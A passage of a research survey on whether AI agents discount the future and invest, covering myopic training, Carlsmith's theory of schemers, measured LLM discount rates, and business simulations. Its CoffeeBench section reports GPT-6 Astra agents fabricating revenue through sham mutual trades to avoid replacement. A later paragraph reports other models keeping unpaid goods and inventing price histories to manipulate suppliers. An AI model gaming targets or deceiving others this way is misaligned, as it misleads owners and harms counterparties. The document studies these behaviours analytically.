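Cooperating lowers an agent's reward by half a point now and raises it by one point at the next step, so it is a small investment that any agent with γ above 0.5 should make. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per step, and one that always defects gets −1/2. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, so their agents should have learned to defect.

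Agents had the intended time horizon when trained with a basic learning method, which makes an action more likely the more reward it earned at that step. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. It regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of learners from the best-scoring fifth, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate.

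The procedure ranked learners by their reward at the last step of the interval. A steady cooperator scores 0 there and a steady defector −1/2, so the procedure tends to copy cooperators even though each learner's own updates favour defection. Only the method of choosing between learners had changed, with the reward and γ the same as before.

This explanation relies on there being several steps between rankings, but some agents cooperated even when the ranking took place after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the ranking also favors cooperators because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, and so is receiving the benefit of that earlier cooperation.

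They tested the two explanations separately. In one experiment they replaced population-based training with a method that adjusted the learners to maximise total reward over the whole interval. These agents cooperated only when the interval was longer than one step. In another experiment they set γ = 0, removed selection between learners, and used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward that follows each action. In three of five runs the agent cooperated about 80–90% of the time.

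If the Q-learning agent's previous action were random, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating would earn −1/2. But the agent usually repeats its last action, so it mostly experiences cooperating after cooperating, which earns 0, or defecting after defecting, which earns −1/2. Cooperation can then look about as good as defection. This agent invests because it misestimates the effect of its present action, even though its objective doesn't refer to the next step.

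As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that the benefit of cooperating goes to whichever learner arrives next. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level of the basic method, although it still reached up to 20% with ten learners and a ranking after every step. A company could similarly move each capped agent to a different project every day, so that an agent that built a paid service would leave the income to its successor.

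The remedy didn't work well in a larger simulation of a news recommender, where showing an article changes readers' interests and affects which readers come back. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made the audience and its interests change faster. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders with population-based training had changed their audience more than equally accurate ones without it.

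These systems were tiny, and in the basic version of the game the agent's whole policy was a single number. The experiments show that a myopic reward can produce an investing agent, but they can't show how often this happens in language models. Still, such selection can easily happen by accident. A company might train several versions of the permit agent on one-day episodes and keep the one with the best results after ninety days. If one version had a slight tendency to build services, the company would probably choose it, even though training never rewarded any version for later income.

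### Goals that outlast the episode

In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines an episode as the stretch of time over which training actively pushes a model to optimise. This may be longer than the unit that seems natural to the designer, such as one game or conversation, and he cites the test by Krueger and colleagues as a reason to check. By his definition, an agent trained on one-day tasks but selected on ninety-day results has an episode longer than a day.

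Even if the designer is right about the length of the episode, the model may care about what happens after it ends. Carlsmith describes two ways this could happen. The first is that goals don't have time limits by default. Suppose training rewards the permit agent for the records it finishes each day. An agent that wants to finish records today and one that wants the archive catalogued will behave identically whenever cataloguing is the best way to do both. Training on such days rewards both agents equally, but only the second has a reason to build the service when it gets the chance.

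The other way requires the model to understand that it is in training. If it cares about what happens after the episode, it has a reason to score well now, so that training doesn't change its goals and it can pursue them later. Such a goal leads to high scores, so training might reinforce it or even create it. Carlsmith calls a model that behaves well in training in order to gain power later a schemer.

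His main counterargument is that training penalises a long-term goal whenever the goal reduces reward within the episode. If the permit agent spends a training day on the service, it finishes no records and scores 0 instead of 100, and training makes that choice less likely. Designers can also look for such cases deliberately, for example by offering the agent many investments that bring returns only after the episode and penalising it for accepting them. This should work best early in training, because a model that recognises the test can decline the investment and keep the goal.

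How much protection this gives a capped agent depends on its training tasks. If the tasks never include a chance to build a source of income, long-term goals don't lower the agent's scores, so training doesn't select against them. An agent that has only catalogued permits could therefore have short-term or long-term goals, and its training scores wouldn't show which. Carlsmith also expects that developers will sometimes want models with long-term goals, since many valuable tasks take a long time. The long horizon would then be intended, but it would still give the agent a reason to invest.

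### Money now or more money later

Researchers have tried to measure language models' time preferences by asking them to choose between sums of money at different dates. The most detailed results for commercial models come from Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026), in *EconEvals*. They told each model that it was choosing for a user, who could receive $100 now or a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. The later sums ranged from $100.10 in a month to $250 in five years. Each model saw every offer twenty times, with the options reversed half the time, and had to explain its choice. They then found the annual interest rate that best matched all of each model's answers.

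They tested 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025:

| Developer | Implied annual interest rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11.4%, Claude 4 Sonnet 6.9%, Claude 4.1 Opus 7.5%, Claude 4.5 Haiku 5.5%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 6.8%, Claude 4.5 Opus 5.3% |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro 7.4%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 4.9%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 5.4%, Gemini 3 Pro Preview 11.3% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o 6.7%, GPT-4.1 4.1%, o4-mini 3.9%, GPT-5 mini 3.8%, GPT-5 4.9% |
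| xAI | Grok 3 Beta 5.9% |

These rates correspond to effective horizons of about 9 to 26 years. Newer models' answers generally fitted a single rate more closely. When the researchers told models which rate to use, all 15 tested this way followed it at least 94% of the time, so arithmetic probably wasn't the obstacle. Giving the user any of 36 names barely changed the rates of the six models tested with them. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was especially impatient over one month, and Fish and colleagues note that this would make sense if it expected some cost or trouble in arranging the later payment.

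In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models whether they themselves would prefer $1,000 now or an amount between $500 and $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, the researchers estimated the delayed sum that the model valued as much as $1,000 now. If that sum is $2,000, for example, the model values a dollar after that delay at half a dollar today.

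GPT-4o's answers closely fitted a hyperbolic discount curve, which is steepest at the start. The usual formula gives a result n months away a weight of 1/(1 + kn), where a larger k means less patience. An exponential curve (a constant γ) fitted poorly. The hyperbolic curve fitted larger models' answers better. All the models predate February 2025, and the main analysis leaves out those whose answers didn't give a consistent curve.

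Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models place considerable weight on the future. That weight depends on k as well as on the shape of the curve, so the shape alone isn't enough to show this. A result five years away has a weight of 0.25 at k = 0.05, but less than 0.02 at k = 1.

Hyperbolic discounting would make an investing agent inconsistent. With k = 1, it prefers 10 credits now to 15 next month, because it values the 15 at only 7.5. But it prefers 15 credits in thirteen months to 10 in twelve. It might therefore plan to start a project next year and then change its mind when the time came to pay for it.

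*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models from 2024 and 2025 with stakes of about 20 cents. Each model saw eight choices between an earlier and a later payment and had to reply with only the number of the first question where it would choose to wait. The researchers also told the models to be future-oriented or present-oriented. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini changed their answers much in the instructed direction. GPT-4o and some others discounted later payments more heavily when told to be future-oriented.

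The same two models also changed their answers depending on the role they were given. They were more willing to wait when told to act as a finance minister and less willing when told to imagine living through a national disaster. When told to act as an AI, they favoured the future. Several of the other models gave answers that were hard to interpret as preferences. Grok-3 and Gemma gave the same answer every time, while GPT-4o and the smaller Llama model gave scattered answers to the same question.

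### Looking inside a model

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, looked for the parts of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model from July 2025, that produce its time preference. They replaced the activity of individual components with activity from a different prompt and checked whether the model's choice changed. The model processes text in a series of layers, and this method and three others all pointed to layers 17 to 35. One component of layer 24 had a particularly strong effect.

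The model represents time horizons from seconds to centuries in roughly the right order. This range narrows to a preference for the short-term or the long-term option where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. The researchers made the long-term answer about 3.4 times more likely relative to the short-term one by adding a signal at layer 22. The opposite signal made the model favour the short term, and stronger signals began to damage its writing.

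The model often failed to use this information properly. In one test it chose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, under various deadlines. With a deadline of one to five years, only the six-month option could pay in time, but the model chose the ten-year option 47–53% of the time. Its choice depended mainly on the order in which the options were listed, and hardly at all on the size of the larger sum. Of the 30 models that Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested, only leading commercial ones, including Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and GPT-5.4, chose correctly 95–100% of the time. Some smaller Claude models did so by following a simple rule that failed at longer deadlines.

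The researchers also gave models a standard questionnaire about money now or later and found discount rates 3 to 8 times lower than people's. People's discount rate, k, was about 0.013, presumably per day, since the questionnaire gives delays in days. A model in this range would choose $100 now unless offered at least about $130 to $180 in six months. At the interest rates that Fish and colleagues found, the figure would be $102 to $106. So a model can be much more patient than people and still much less patient than the models in *EconEvals*.

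In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found that most models didn't discount delayed rewards normally. They tested open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3 families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The models chose between a smaller sum, often available the same day, and a larger one up to 180 days later. A consistent chooser should require a larger premium for a longer wait. Qwen3-4B's answers implied the reverse, and most of the others showed no sensible pattern, though Qwen3-8B was the clearest exception.

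### Why the results disagree

Studies also disagree about the same model. GPT-4o's answers implied a moderate interest rate of 6.7% in one study, fit a smooth hyperbolic curve in another and were scattered in a third. The studies may have used different versions of the model, but their questions also differed, and GPT-4o's stated time preference seems to depend heavily on how researchers ask about it.

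One difference is that *EconEvals* has the model choose for a user rather than for itself. A sensible adviser choosing for a user would follow Fisher's theorem and compare the later sum with what the user could earn on savings or would pay on a loan. Rates of 4% to 11% are about what such an adviser might use. The scores may therefore measure what a model thinks is reasonable for a user, not necessarily how much weight it gives its own future results. Mazeika and colleagues asked about the model's own preference, but it isn't clear what $1,000 would mean to a model that has nothing to spend it on.

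How a model is asked to answer also affects how patient it appears. Fish and colleagues asked for an explanation, which gives a model room to calculate, while Mazyaki and colleagues allowed only a number that summed up eight choices. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that reasoning step by step made a 4-billion-parameter model less patient and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient. Tak and colleagues also found that Qwen3-8B's trade-off between delay and premium changed when it reasoned before answering.

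Some of the offers are also poor tests of a patient model. In one question, Mazyaki and colleagues offered 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks. At an interest rate of 5% a year, waiting four weeks for 20 cents costs less than a tenth of a cent, so any model in the *EconEvals* table should wait. In one of Tak and colleagues' two sets of questions, the premium was always at least 16% and the extra wait never more than six weeks. A patient model should accept every later payment in that set, so its answers would not show how it weighs delay. This could explain some of the missing patterns, though not why Qwen3-4B accepted smaller premiums for longer waits.

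Models may also be imitating people. Economists and psychologists have published many experiments with questions like these, and a model could have learned typical human answers from its training text. Imitation might explain GPT-4o's hyperbolic curve, since people tend to discount hyperbolically, and it would fit the impatience of some models when they play a person in a disaster. But it doesn't explain why the models that Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested were more patient than people, or why most of those that Tak and colleagues tested resembled neither people nor a consistent investor.

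Model size and age probably explain much of the rest. The erratic answers come mostly from small or older models, and the deadline test shows the same divide between leading commercial models and others. The newest model named in the five studies is GPT-5.4, and the *EconEvals* interest rates only cover models up to November 2025. If consistency has continued to improve, current models may have more stable preferences than these studies suggest, but their interest rates could be higher or lower.

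### What a stated choice says about investing

None of the measured interest rates, if taken at face value, would stop a capped agent from investing. If the permit agent discounted at 11.4% a year, the highest rate in the *EconEvals* table, its gain from building the service would fall only from 1,200 records to about 1,175. That rate is about 0.03% a day, far below the daily rate of 13.6% at which the 10-credit project stops being worthwhile. The differences between models would hardly matter for an investment that paid off in weeks, though they would for one that took years.

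Even so, these models might not build the service. The questions state both sums and both dates and treat the later payment as certain. An agent at work has to think of the investment, estimate what it will earn and judge whether customers will come, and a patient model could fail at any of these steps. A model that values later records almost as much as today's could also decline to build a paid service because it doubts that its owner wants one.

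The choices also have no consequences for the model. The permit agent, by contrast, has to stop cataloguing for five days to build the service, even though its instructions tell it to catalogue. A model trained on short tasks with immediate scores may have learned to keep working on its current task, whatever it answers about $100. A model that answers questions about money erratically might still build a service just because its instructions mention one.

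The deadline test is closer to an agent's situation because the model has to apply a horizon set by someone else. An owner who tells an agent with a spending cap that its project ends in ninety days expects it to ignore anything that pays later. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that several leading models could apply a deadline in a simple choice, but many smaller ones couldn't. An agent built on a model that can't might invest in something that pays only after the project ends, even if the agent has no long-term goal.

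## Do language-model agents invest when the return comes late?

When leading models are asked to choose between money now and money later, their answers suggest they are patient enough to make any investment that pays off within weeks. Several simulations published in 2025 and 2026 test whether agents also act that patiently. In these simulations, agents can give something up early in a run to earn more later.

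### Training or bidding for jobs

In *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026) simulated a 100-round freelance market called AI-Work. In each round an agent either bids for jobs or trains one of its skills, and it earns nothing in a round spent training. Training closes a tenth of the gap between the agent's skill and the maximum of 1, so an agent at 0.5 rises to 0.55 and an agent at 0.9 only to 0.91. A more skilled agent does better work, which improves its public reputation and helps it win later jobs, though clients also care about price.

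Eight models competed with two agents that followed fixed rules. These are averages over ten runs:

| Agent | Rounds spent training | Total earnings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.9% | $727 |
| GPT-5 | 1.9% | $703 |
| GLM-4.5 | 5.6% | $649 |
| Qwen3-235B | 10.9% | $587 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0% | $494 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 6.0% | $458 |
| Kimi K2 | 12.0% | $443 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.0% | $212 |
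| "Specialist" rule | 20.8% | $375 |
| "Greedy" rule | 11.1% | $284 |

The models trained very little, but that alone is weak evidence of short-sightedness. The two that earned the most trained in fewer than 3% of rounds. Models could also invest by bidding low, which gives up income now for a job that can build reputation. GPT-OSS-120B may have done this. It won 93% of its bids by charging about 55% of the posted budget, and ended with one of the best reputations.

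A better test is whether agents train more when they give up less income by training. Chiu and colleagues simulated recessions in which job budgets fell to $1 and few jobs appeared, so w, the value of the agent's time elsewhere, fell close to zero. Agents with a standard prompt trained in 2.3% of rounds in normal times and 14.0% in recessions. The investment condition predicts an increase. But these agents still didn't train in most recession rounds, even though bidding could earn them very little. Some of those bids may have been worth making for reputation.

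A different prompt also changed how much agents trained. It told them to assess their own skills, study their competitors and plan over several rounds, including when to train. With the same underlying model, these agents trained in 8.9% of normal rounds and 25.3% of recession rounds. In a separate comparison, they had about one and a half times the market share of agents with standard prompts.

The experiment closest to a test of planning depth added and removed parts of this prompt. Agents averaged a 13.9% market share with the planning part and 11.1% without it. The self-assessment part made a larger difference, 14.8% compared with 10.2%. The experiment varied whether agents received advice on planning, not how many rounds ahead they looked, and it measured market share rather than training.

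Agents also responded to the return on training. They trained more when clients paid for quality instead of a flat fee, and less when the market published winning prices and agents could undercut one another. The effect on training was weaker than the effects on prices and quality, and it varied with the reputation rules.

When a previously low-paying type of job became valuable at round 30, agents with a standard prompt moved their training towards it more aggressively than agents with the planning prompt. But they then moved fewer of their bids to those jobs than the planning-prompt agents did, so much of the extra training brought them little.

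### Raising money before it runs out

In AI-Work, an agent gives up a round of income to train. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) introduces EnterpriseArena, a simulation in which an agent can often prepare for the future at almost no cost. The agent manages the finances of a lending company for 132 months, starting with $15 million in cash. If cash falls below zero, the run ends with a score of zero.

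Each month the agent can make up to 20 enquiries about the company and the market. It then either closes the books, which gives it an accurate picture of the company's position, requests capital, or passes. A request may fail, and if it succeeds, 70% to 100% of the money arrives one to six months later. Most failed runs ended between months 40 and 60, when the economy turned bad. An agent therefore has to request capital while it still appears to have plenty.

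Two finance professionals kept the company alive to the end and raised $207.1 million on average. The best model, Qwen3.5-9B, raised $92.4 million and survived in four of its five runs. The professionals made far fewer requests than the model, but 75% of their requests succeeded, compared with 24% of the model's. The professionals closed the books in 94% of months and built up more than $150 million in cash within about the first 20 months.

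If the two professionals each completed the simulation once, the reported spread around their average means that one raised about $110 million and the other about $304 million. The lower figure is not far above the best model's average, so the gap between humans and models in money raised depends largely on the higher-scoring professional. The gap in reliability is clearer, since most models usually ran out of cash.

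GPT-5.4 passed in 99.1% of months and never survived. Passing gained it nothing because unused actions did not carry over to later months. It could have asked for equity, which the company never has to repay. The main drawback was that each successful equity request makes the next one harder. Almost any agent that gave weight to later months should have asked. In one run described by Han and colleagues, the model examined the company in month 0, relied on increasingly old information until month 27, and then did nothing until the cash ran out.

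Qwen3.5-397B failed differently. In the run that Han and colleagues describe, it kept making forecasts but almost never closed the books, so it never checked the optimistic plan it had formed in month 0. It asked for money only when its cash had almost run out, which is too late when funds can take six months to arrive. It survived one run of five, while its much smaller relative survived four. So few runs are only weak evidence that smaller models do better.

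Most runs failed, but the headline survival rate of 16% that Han and colleagues report does not match their own table. The rates for the eleven models average 19%, and 16% is correct only if Gemini 3.1 Pro is left out. The table's average row gives 26% because it includes the professionals' 100%. Gemini's survival rate of 50% is impossible with five runs. Its average score and spread fit two runs, one of which survived, and in that case 9 of 52 runs survived, or 17%.

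### Buying productive assets early

*SidConArena* (Feng, Chen and He, 2026) adapts a board game in which players trade resources, convert them into other resources and bid for permanent assets, some of which increase production. A good player buys such assets early and converts its production into points near the end, much like the reinvesting agent.

Feng and colleagues found that agents often made choices that were reasonable one turn at a time, such as conserving resources, but failed to buy productive assets early and reached the last turns with little capacity to score. The researchers based this finding on reading game logs and illustrate it with one case, but do not report how often it happened.

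The software around the models may have contributed. It handled trading, production and bidding in separate model calls and gave each call only the information selected as relevant to that phase. The agent also received a plan for the turn, but separating the phases could still have made it harder to connect a trade now with an asset several turns later.

The game also has a version of a spending cap. Players bid with tokens called ships and cannot bid more than they hold, but they can trade for more. Feng and colleagues criticise GPT-4o-mini for giving three units of industry, with a listed value of 3, for a ship with a listed value of 1, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for selling a ship at twice its listed value. The listed values alone cannot show whether either trade was a mistake, because that depends on what the ship could have won at auction. If one more ship would win a productive asset, its value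 to the player is λ, which can be well above the listed value.

The models in this study include GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which are older than the strongest models of autumn 2026.

### Stronger models in 2026

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in a simulated coffee trade with two farmers, two roasters and two retailers. The tested model ran one roaster for 90 days, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the other five firms. Each firm started with $7,000 and had to maximise its net income. Over three runs each, Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned an average of $15,925 and GPT-6 Astra $14,369. Claude Opus 5.5 came next with $5,577, and Gemini 3.8 Flash lost $210. A simple fixed-rule program earned $3,163.

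The clearest investment available was a $2,500 upgrade that raised a roaster's daily limit from 50 kg of green beans to 90 kg, starting three days after purchase. Only GPT-6 Astra bought it, in one of the 24 model runs.

The upgrade probably wasn't a good purchase, so this result is weaker evidence of a reluctance to invest than it looks. Sugiura and colleagues estimate that if the two roasters shared the farms' output equally, each would receive about 3,400 kg over the run. That is 38 kg a day, well within the original limit. At their optimistic prices, ordinary roasted coffee brings in about $9.26 a kilogram more than it costs, so the upgrade pays for itself after about 270 kg of extra sales. It would produce those sales only if a roaster took beans from its rival or needed the capacity during a busy period, such as the two-week festival. Sugiura and colleagues estimate that if the rival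 left the market, the upgrade would raise achievable income from $50,800 to $66,900.

The leading models did invest in other ways. Claude Sonnet 5.5 offered farmers an average of 15% less than their asking price, while the other models offered 2% to 9% less. Farmers rejected more of its offers, but their asking prices fell furthest in its runs, and it eventually paid about $4 a kilogram while the others paid $5 to $7. Whether or not it planned this, it in effect accepted more failed purchases early in return for cheaper supplies later, with most of the benefit coming at the farmers' expense.

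GPT-6 Astra wrote a trading program that accepted good offers, paid bills and listed stock. The program issued more than half of the model's market commands. Writing it took work at the start and saved work later. Writing programs took no simulated time, so this investment did not count toward the limit of 20 market actions a day. When Sugiura and colleagues set the model to its lowest reasoning effort, it wrote no such programs, made almost twice as many model calls and earned $4,538.

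Vending-Bench 2 has a model run a business for longer. Each model starts with $500 and has a simulated year to earn as much as it can from one vending machine, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* in September 2026, with an average of $15,515. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 in runs that month, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235, which was less than the older Claude Opus 5's $11,182.

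Epoch AI reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year. The best model therefore makes about a quarter of what seems possible. But the score also depends on pricing, negotiation and the choice of suppliers, so it doesn't show how much of the shortfall comes from investing too little.

According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report from mid-November, Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth in a benchmark where models run a vending machine for a year. It placed small orders and so missed wholesale prices. This was a missed investment, because a large order ties up money now to reduce the cost of each later sale. The model also recognised the test, remembered details from its documentation, and suspected that suppliers and customers were part of a trap. It was partly right, because the benchmark includes suppliers that cheat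 or go out of business. An agent that expects to lose its deposit has a good reason to order little, even if it values later returns.

### Revenue without a business

A performance target with a near deadline gives an agent a reason to look for a faster way to meet it than investing. Sugiura and colleagues tested this in CoffeeBench runs of 30 days instead of 90. They told both roasters that the board would replace them if they missed a revenue target of $20,000, which was more than any model had reached in 30 days without a target. GPT-6 Astra always ran one roaster, and the researchers varied the model running the other.

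On the first day of a run, GPT-6 Astra proposed that the two firms sell each other 30 kg of roasted coffee at $1,000 a kilogram. Each firm could then record $30,000 of revenue without gaining any real customers. The proposal allowed 90 days for payment, so neither firm would have to pay before the run ended.

Whether such trades happened depended on which model ran the second roaster. They took place in all three runs with another GPT-6 Astra or with Kimi K3.1 Pro, in two of three with Gemini 3.8 Flash, and in none with Claude Sonnet 5.5. In the main 90-day runs, which had no such target, no tested model traded with its rival or sent it a message.

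Two GPT-6 Astra agents also inflated their profits under a net-income target of $8,000. In one run, each sold the other a kilogram of green coffee for $12,000, about 1,700 times its cost. The accounting rules kept unsold stock at its purchase price, so each agent recorded a profit of almost $12,000 on its sale and no loss on the coffee it had bought. One of them then turned down real orders because filling them would have used up the expensive coffee. When the rules reduced unsold stock to its market value at the end, the agents made inflated trades in one of three runs rather than all three.

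These trades are not investments, because they create nothing that earns money later. They show what an agent may do when its score includes sales but leaves out bills due after the deadline. The agent with a five-day horizon has the same incentive to take a loan that falls due on day 10. But Sugiura and colleagues did not give agents the same target over a longer run, so their results don't show that the short deadline caused the false revenue.

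The inflated trades stopped when the revenue-target prompt included an added sentence that either warned of an audit or called such trades fraud. Two GPT-6 Astra agents made none in any of the three runs. Average revenue fell from $34,514 to a little over $17,000, below the target. The agents tried to reach the target by selling real coffee below cost and lost money.

### What counts on the last day

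How much an agent should invest depends on what the score includes when the run ends. The five simulations differ considerably on this:

| Study | What the score counts | Value of investing near the end |
|---|---|---|
| Chiu and colleagues | Earnings and market share during 100 rounds | None, because remaining skill and reputation don't count |
| Han and colleagues | Cash, plus five times the last year's revenue, minus $5,000 per enquiry | High for new capital, if it arrives in time |
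| Feng and colleagues | Resources and points held at the end, without discounting | Low for productive assets, which count only through what they produce |
| Sugiura and colleagues | Net income over 90 days, after reducing the value of overpriced stock | None for the upgrade unless extra sales cover its cost |
| Andon Labs | Bank balance after one year | None for stock that doesn't sell in time |

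EnterpriseArena is the exception because it places a large value on money held at the end. The human professionals' average score was $152.2 million, of which $136.7 million was cash. The scoring formula also doesn't subtract unpaid debt, so a loan that arrived in the last few months and fell due after the end would raise the score by almost its full amount. An agent that borrowed heavily near the end would be following the scoring rule correctly, though the borrowing might be bad for the company's owners.

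In the other four, an agent should invest early and stop when too little time remains to recover the investment. An average over the whole run may not show whether it did. For example, an agent that trains in 5% of AI-Work's rounds may have trained in the first five, when it has the most time to benefit from the added skill, or in the last five, when training is wasted.

SidConArena's final score has no discounting, but the formula Feng and colleagues give for valuing a position during the game discounts future production by γ. An agent that used this formula with γ below 1 would buy fewer productive assets than the final score justifies.

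### Why agents invest too little

Agents that invest too little might not value the later results, might not foresee them, or might lose track of their plan. The first explanation has the least support. GPT-5.4 didn't need to be patient to request capital in a month when it would otherwise do nothing. In AI-Work, a prompt about planning nearly quadrupled the amount of training in normal rounds. A model with a fixed and strong preference for immediate income would be unlikely to respond this way. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the prompt may have changed what the agent treated as its goal as well as what it noticed.

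The effect of reasoning effort also suggests that the problem is often working out what to do. In CoffeeBench, Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned $15,925 at its highest effort setting and $3,705 at its lowest. Six of the eight models earned less at low effort, while the other two, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash, earned more. Reasoning can also change a model's stated patience, but a simpler explanation is that models find fewer good trades and write fewer useful programs when they reason less.

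Failures of foresight are easiest to see in EnterpriseArena, where Qwen3.5-397B put a great deal of effort into forecasting but got its forecasts wrong because it hadn't checked the company's accounts. Poor foresight may also explain the missed assets in SidConArena, since an agent has to estimate several turns of production to see what an asset is worth. But an agent that made a good plan and then forgot it could miss them too.

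In other runs, agents more clearly lost track. GPT-5.4 stopped engaging with its company. Chiu and colleagues attribute Llama 4 Maverick's poor result to its failure to bid and train consistently across rounds. In *Vending-Bench*, the predecessor of Vending-Bench 2, Backlund and Petersson (2025) reported that every tested model had runs in which it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or fell into long irrelevant digressions from which it rarely recovered. Running out of space in the context window, the text a model can take in at once, doesn't seem to explain these failures, because they had no clear connection with when the window filled up.

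The evidence points more to poor foresight and poor follow-through than to indifference to the future. However, it comes mostly from models released before the middle of 2026, and the newest models seem to have less trouble with both. In one CoffeeBench run, GPT-6 Astra proposed on day 4 to make its false sales near day 26 and keep the purchased goods until the last day, and explained how the accounts would treat them. Claude Opus 5.5 kept a record of bills, expected payments and tasks for the next day, and predicted on day 14 that its cash would be low on day 19. These agents can connect a present action with a result days or weeks later, but they may not always choose the best investment.

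### Caps, run length and earning unasked

None of these studies varied a spending cap and the planning horizon together. Their limits, such as three jobs per round in AI-Work and 20 market actions a day in CoffeeBench, stayed the same throughout the main comparisons. The results therefore can't show whether a tighter cap makes an agent invest more, or whether the effect depends on how much time remains.

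CoffeeBench comes closest to varying the horizon, because some models ran the same roaster for both 30 and 90 days without a special target. GPT-6 Astra's income averaged about $102 a day in the short runs and $160 in the long ones, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's averaged $144 and $177. Claude Opus 5.5 made about $62 a day in both. The first two may have earned more per day in the long runs because they had more time to use their programs or bring down suppliers' prices. But the festival and the supply shortage also took up different shares of the two runs, and the start and end of a run matter more when it is short. The comparison doesn't show that any model planned differently because it had more time.

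These simulations also give little evidence about whether an agent with another job would start earning money unasked. The agents in CoffeeBench and Vending-Bench 2 were supposed to make money, so looking for more income was part of their task. They sometimes used methods an owner wouldn't want. Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for and that Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories to influence suppliers. The permit agent's case is different because a paid service would be its own idea. Even if such an agent started a service, that alone wouldn't show that its cap or a long horizon was the reason. Researchers would also need to know whether the same agent would have built the service with a larger allowance or less time.

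## What does an agent give up by being myopic?

A short horizon keeps an agent from building things its owner would welcome as well as things its owner doesn't want. The reinvesting agent gives a first measure of the lost output. Suppose it starts with one unit of capital, which yields 0.2 units a day, and has thirty days. If it produces from the first day, it makes 0.2 × 30 = 6 units of output. If it reinvests for 25 days, its capital grows to e⁵, or about 148 units, which yield about 148 units of output in the last five days. An agent that never invests therefore makes 96% less than it could have.

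The loss appears abruptly as the horizon shrinks. Suppose an agent uses a rolling horizon, meaning that it always looks a fixed number of days ahead, or to the deadline if that is closer, and revises its plan as time passes. Reinvestment increases total output only when more than five days remain, so an agent that looks 4 days ahead never reinvests and makes 6 units. An agent that looks 6 days ahead plans to reinvest for one day and then produce for five. The next day it again looks 6 days ahead, so it plans another day of reinvestment. It keeps reinvesting until five days remain, then produces, and makes the full 148 units. Looking two days further ahead therefore raises output almost 25-fold, and looking further than that adds nothing.

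Without an end date, the second agent still plans each day to start producing tomorrow, so it keeps reinvesting and never produces anything. The agent that looks 4 days ahead makes 0.2 units a day indefinitely. The owner could make the second agent finish each six-day plan before making another. It would then reinvest for one day and produce for five, and its output would rise by 22% each cycle. But under the same rule it would make only 9.5 units in the thirty-day task, because it would spend most of its time producing with very little capital.

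### A fishery with a rolling horizon

Fish left in the sea are also an investment, because they grow and breed. In *Playing games against nature*, Ermon, Conrad and colleagues (2012) looked for the most profitable way to manage Pacific halibut in one area off Alaska. They fitted a model to records from 1975 to 2007, assumed that the fish reproduced each year as poorly as the records allowed, and discounted profits at 5% a year. Each fishing season has a fixed cost of $5 million, and fish cost more to catch when they are scarce.

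The best 33-year plan closes the fishery for years at a time. In its first year, the fleet fishes only if the stock is above about 177 million pounds, and then reduces it to 133 million. The plan earns $905.1 million in present value. A manager who makes a new 33-year plan every year, and carries out only the first year of each, earns $873.6 million, 3.5% less.

Most of even this small loss comes from where the comparison stops. The fixed plan ends with a very large catch because fish left after the last year have no value in it. The rolling manager always plans 33 years ahead, so it leaves a breeding stock. Based on the model's figures, those remaining fish would have added about $31 million to the value of the final catch, almost the whole difference.

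But a 33-year horizon is long, so the comparison doesn't show how much a manager with a short one would lose, which the model can be used to estimate roughly. A manager who looked only one year ahead would catch every fish worth catching, leave about 70 million pounds each season, and earn roughly $150 million, a sixth of the best result. A manager who looked two years ahead would plan to wait a year and then catch everything worth catching, and a year later he would make the same plan again, like the agent that looks 6 days ahead. But a fish stock grows more slowly as it gets larger, and above about 190 million pounds another year's growth would no longer be worth the wait. He would then fish the stock down to about 150 million pounds, and would earn roughly $800 million in all. For comparison, Ermon and colleagues calculate that the harvest rates actually used in those years would have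 earned $707 million.

In both cases, most of the loss comes from a horizon too short to recover the investment. The gain from waiting to catch fish makes up for the delay within a year, so two years of foresight are almost enough, whereas reinvested capital takes five days to pay back. The manager knows to stop waiting when growth slows, but the agent's capital always yields 0.2 a day, so only a deadline stops the agent from reinvesting.

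With diminishing returns, a planner who looks only a few periods ahead can lose little. In Cai and Nitta's model with α = 0.5 and β = 0.9, the patient planner invests 45% of output. A planner who always looked three periods ahead, counting the current one, would invest 39% and, once capital stabilized, consume 97% as much as the patient planner. One who looked two periods ahead would invest 31% and consume 86% as much. Only a planner who looked no further than the current period would lose everything, because capital wears out each period and he would never replace it.

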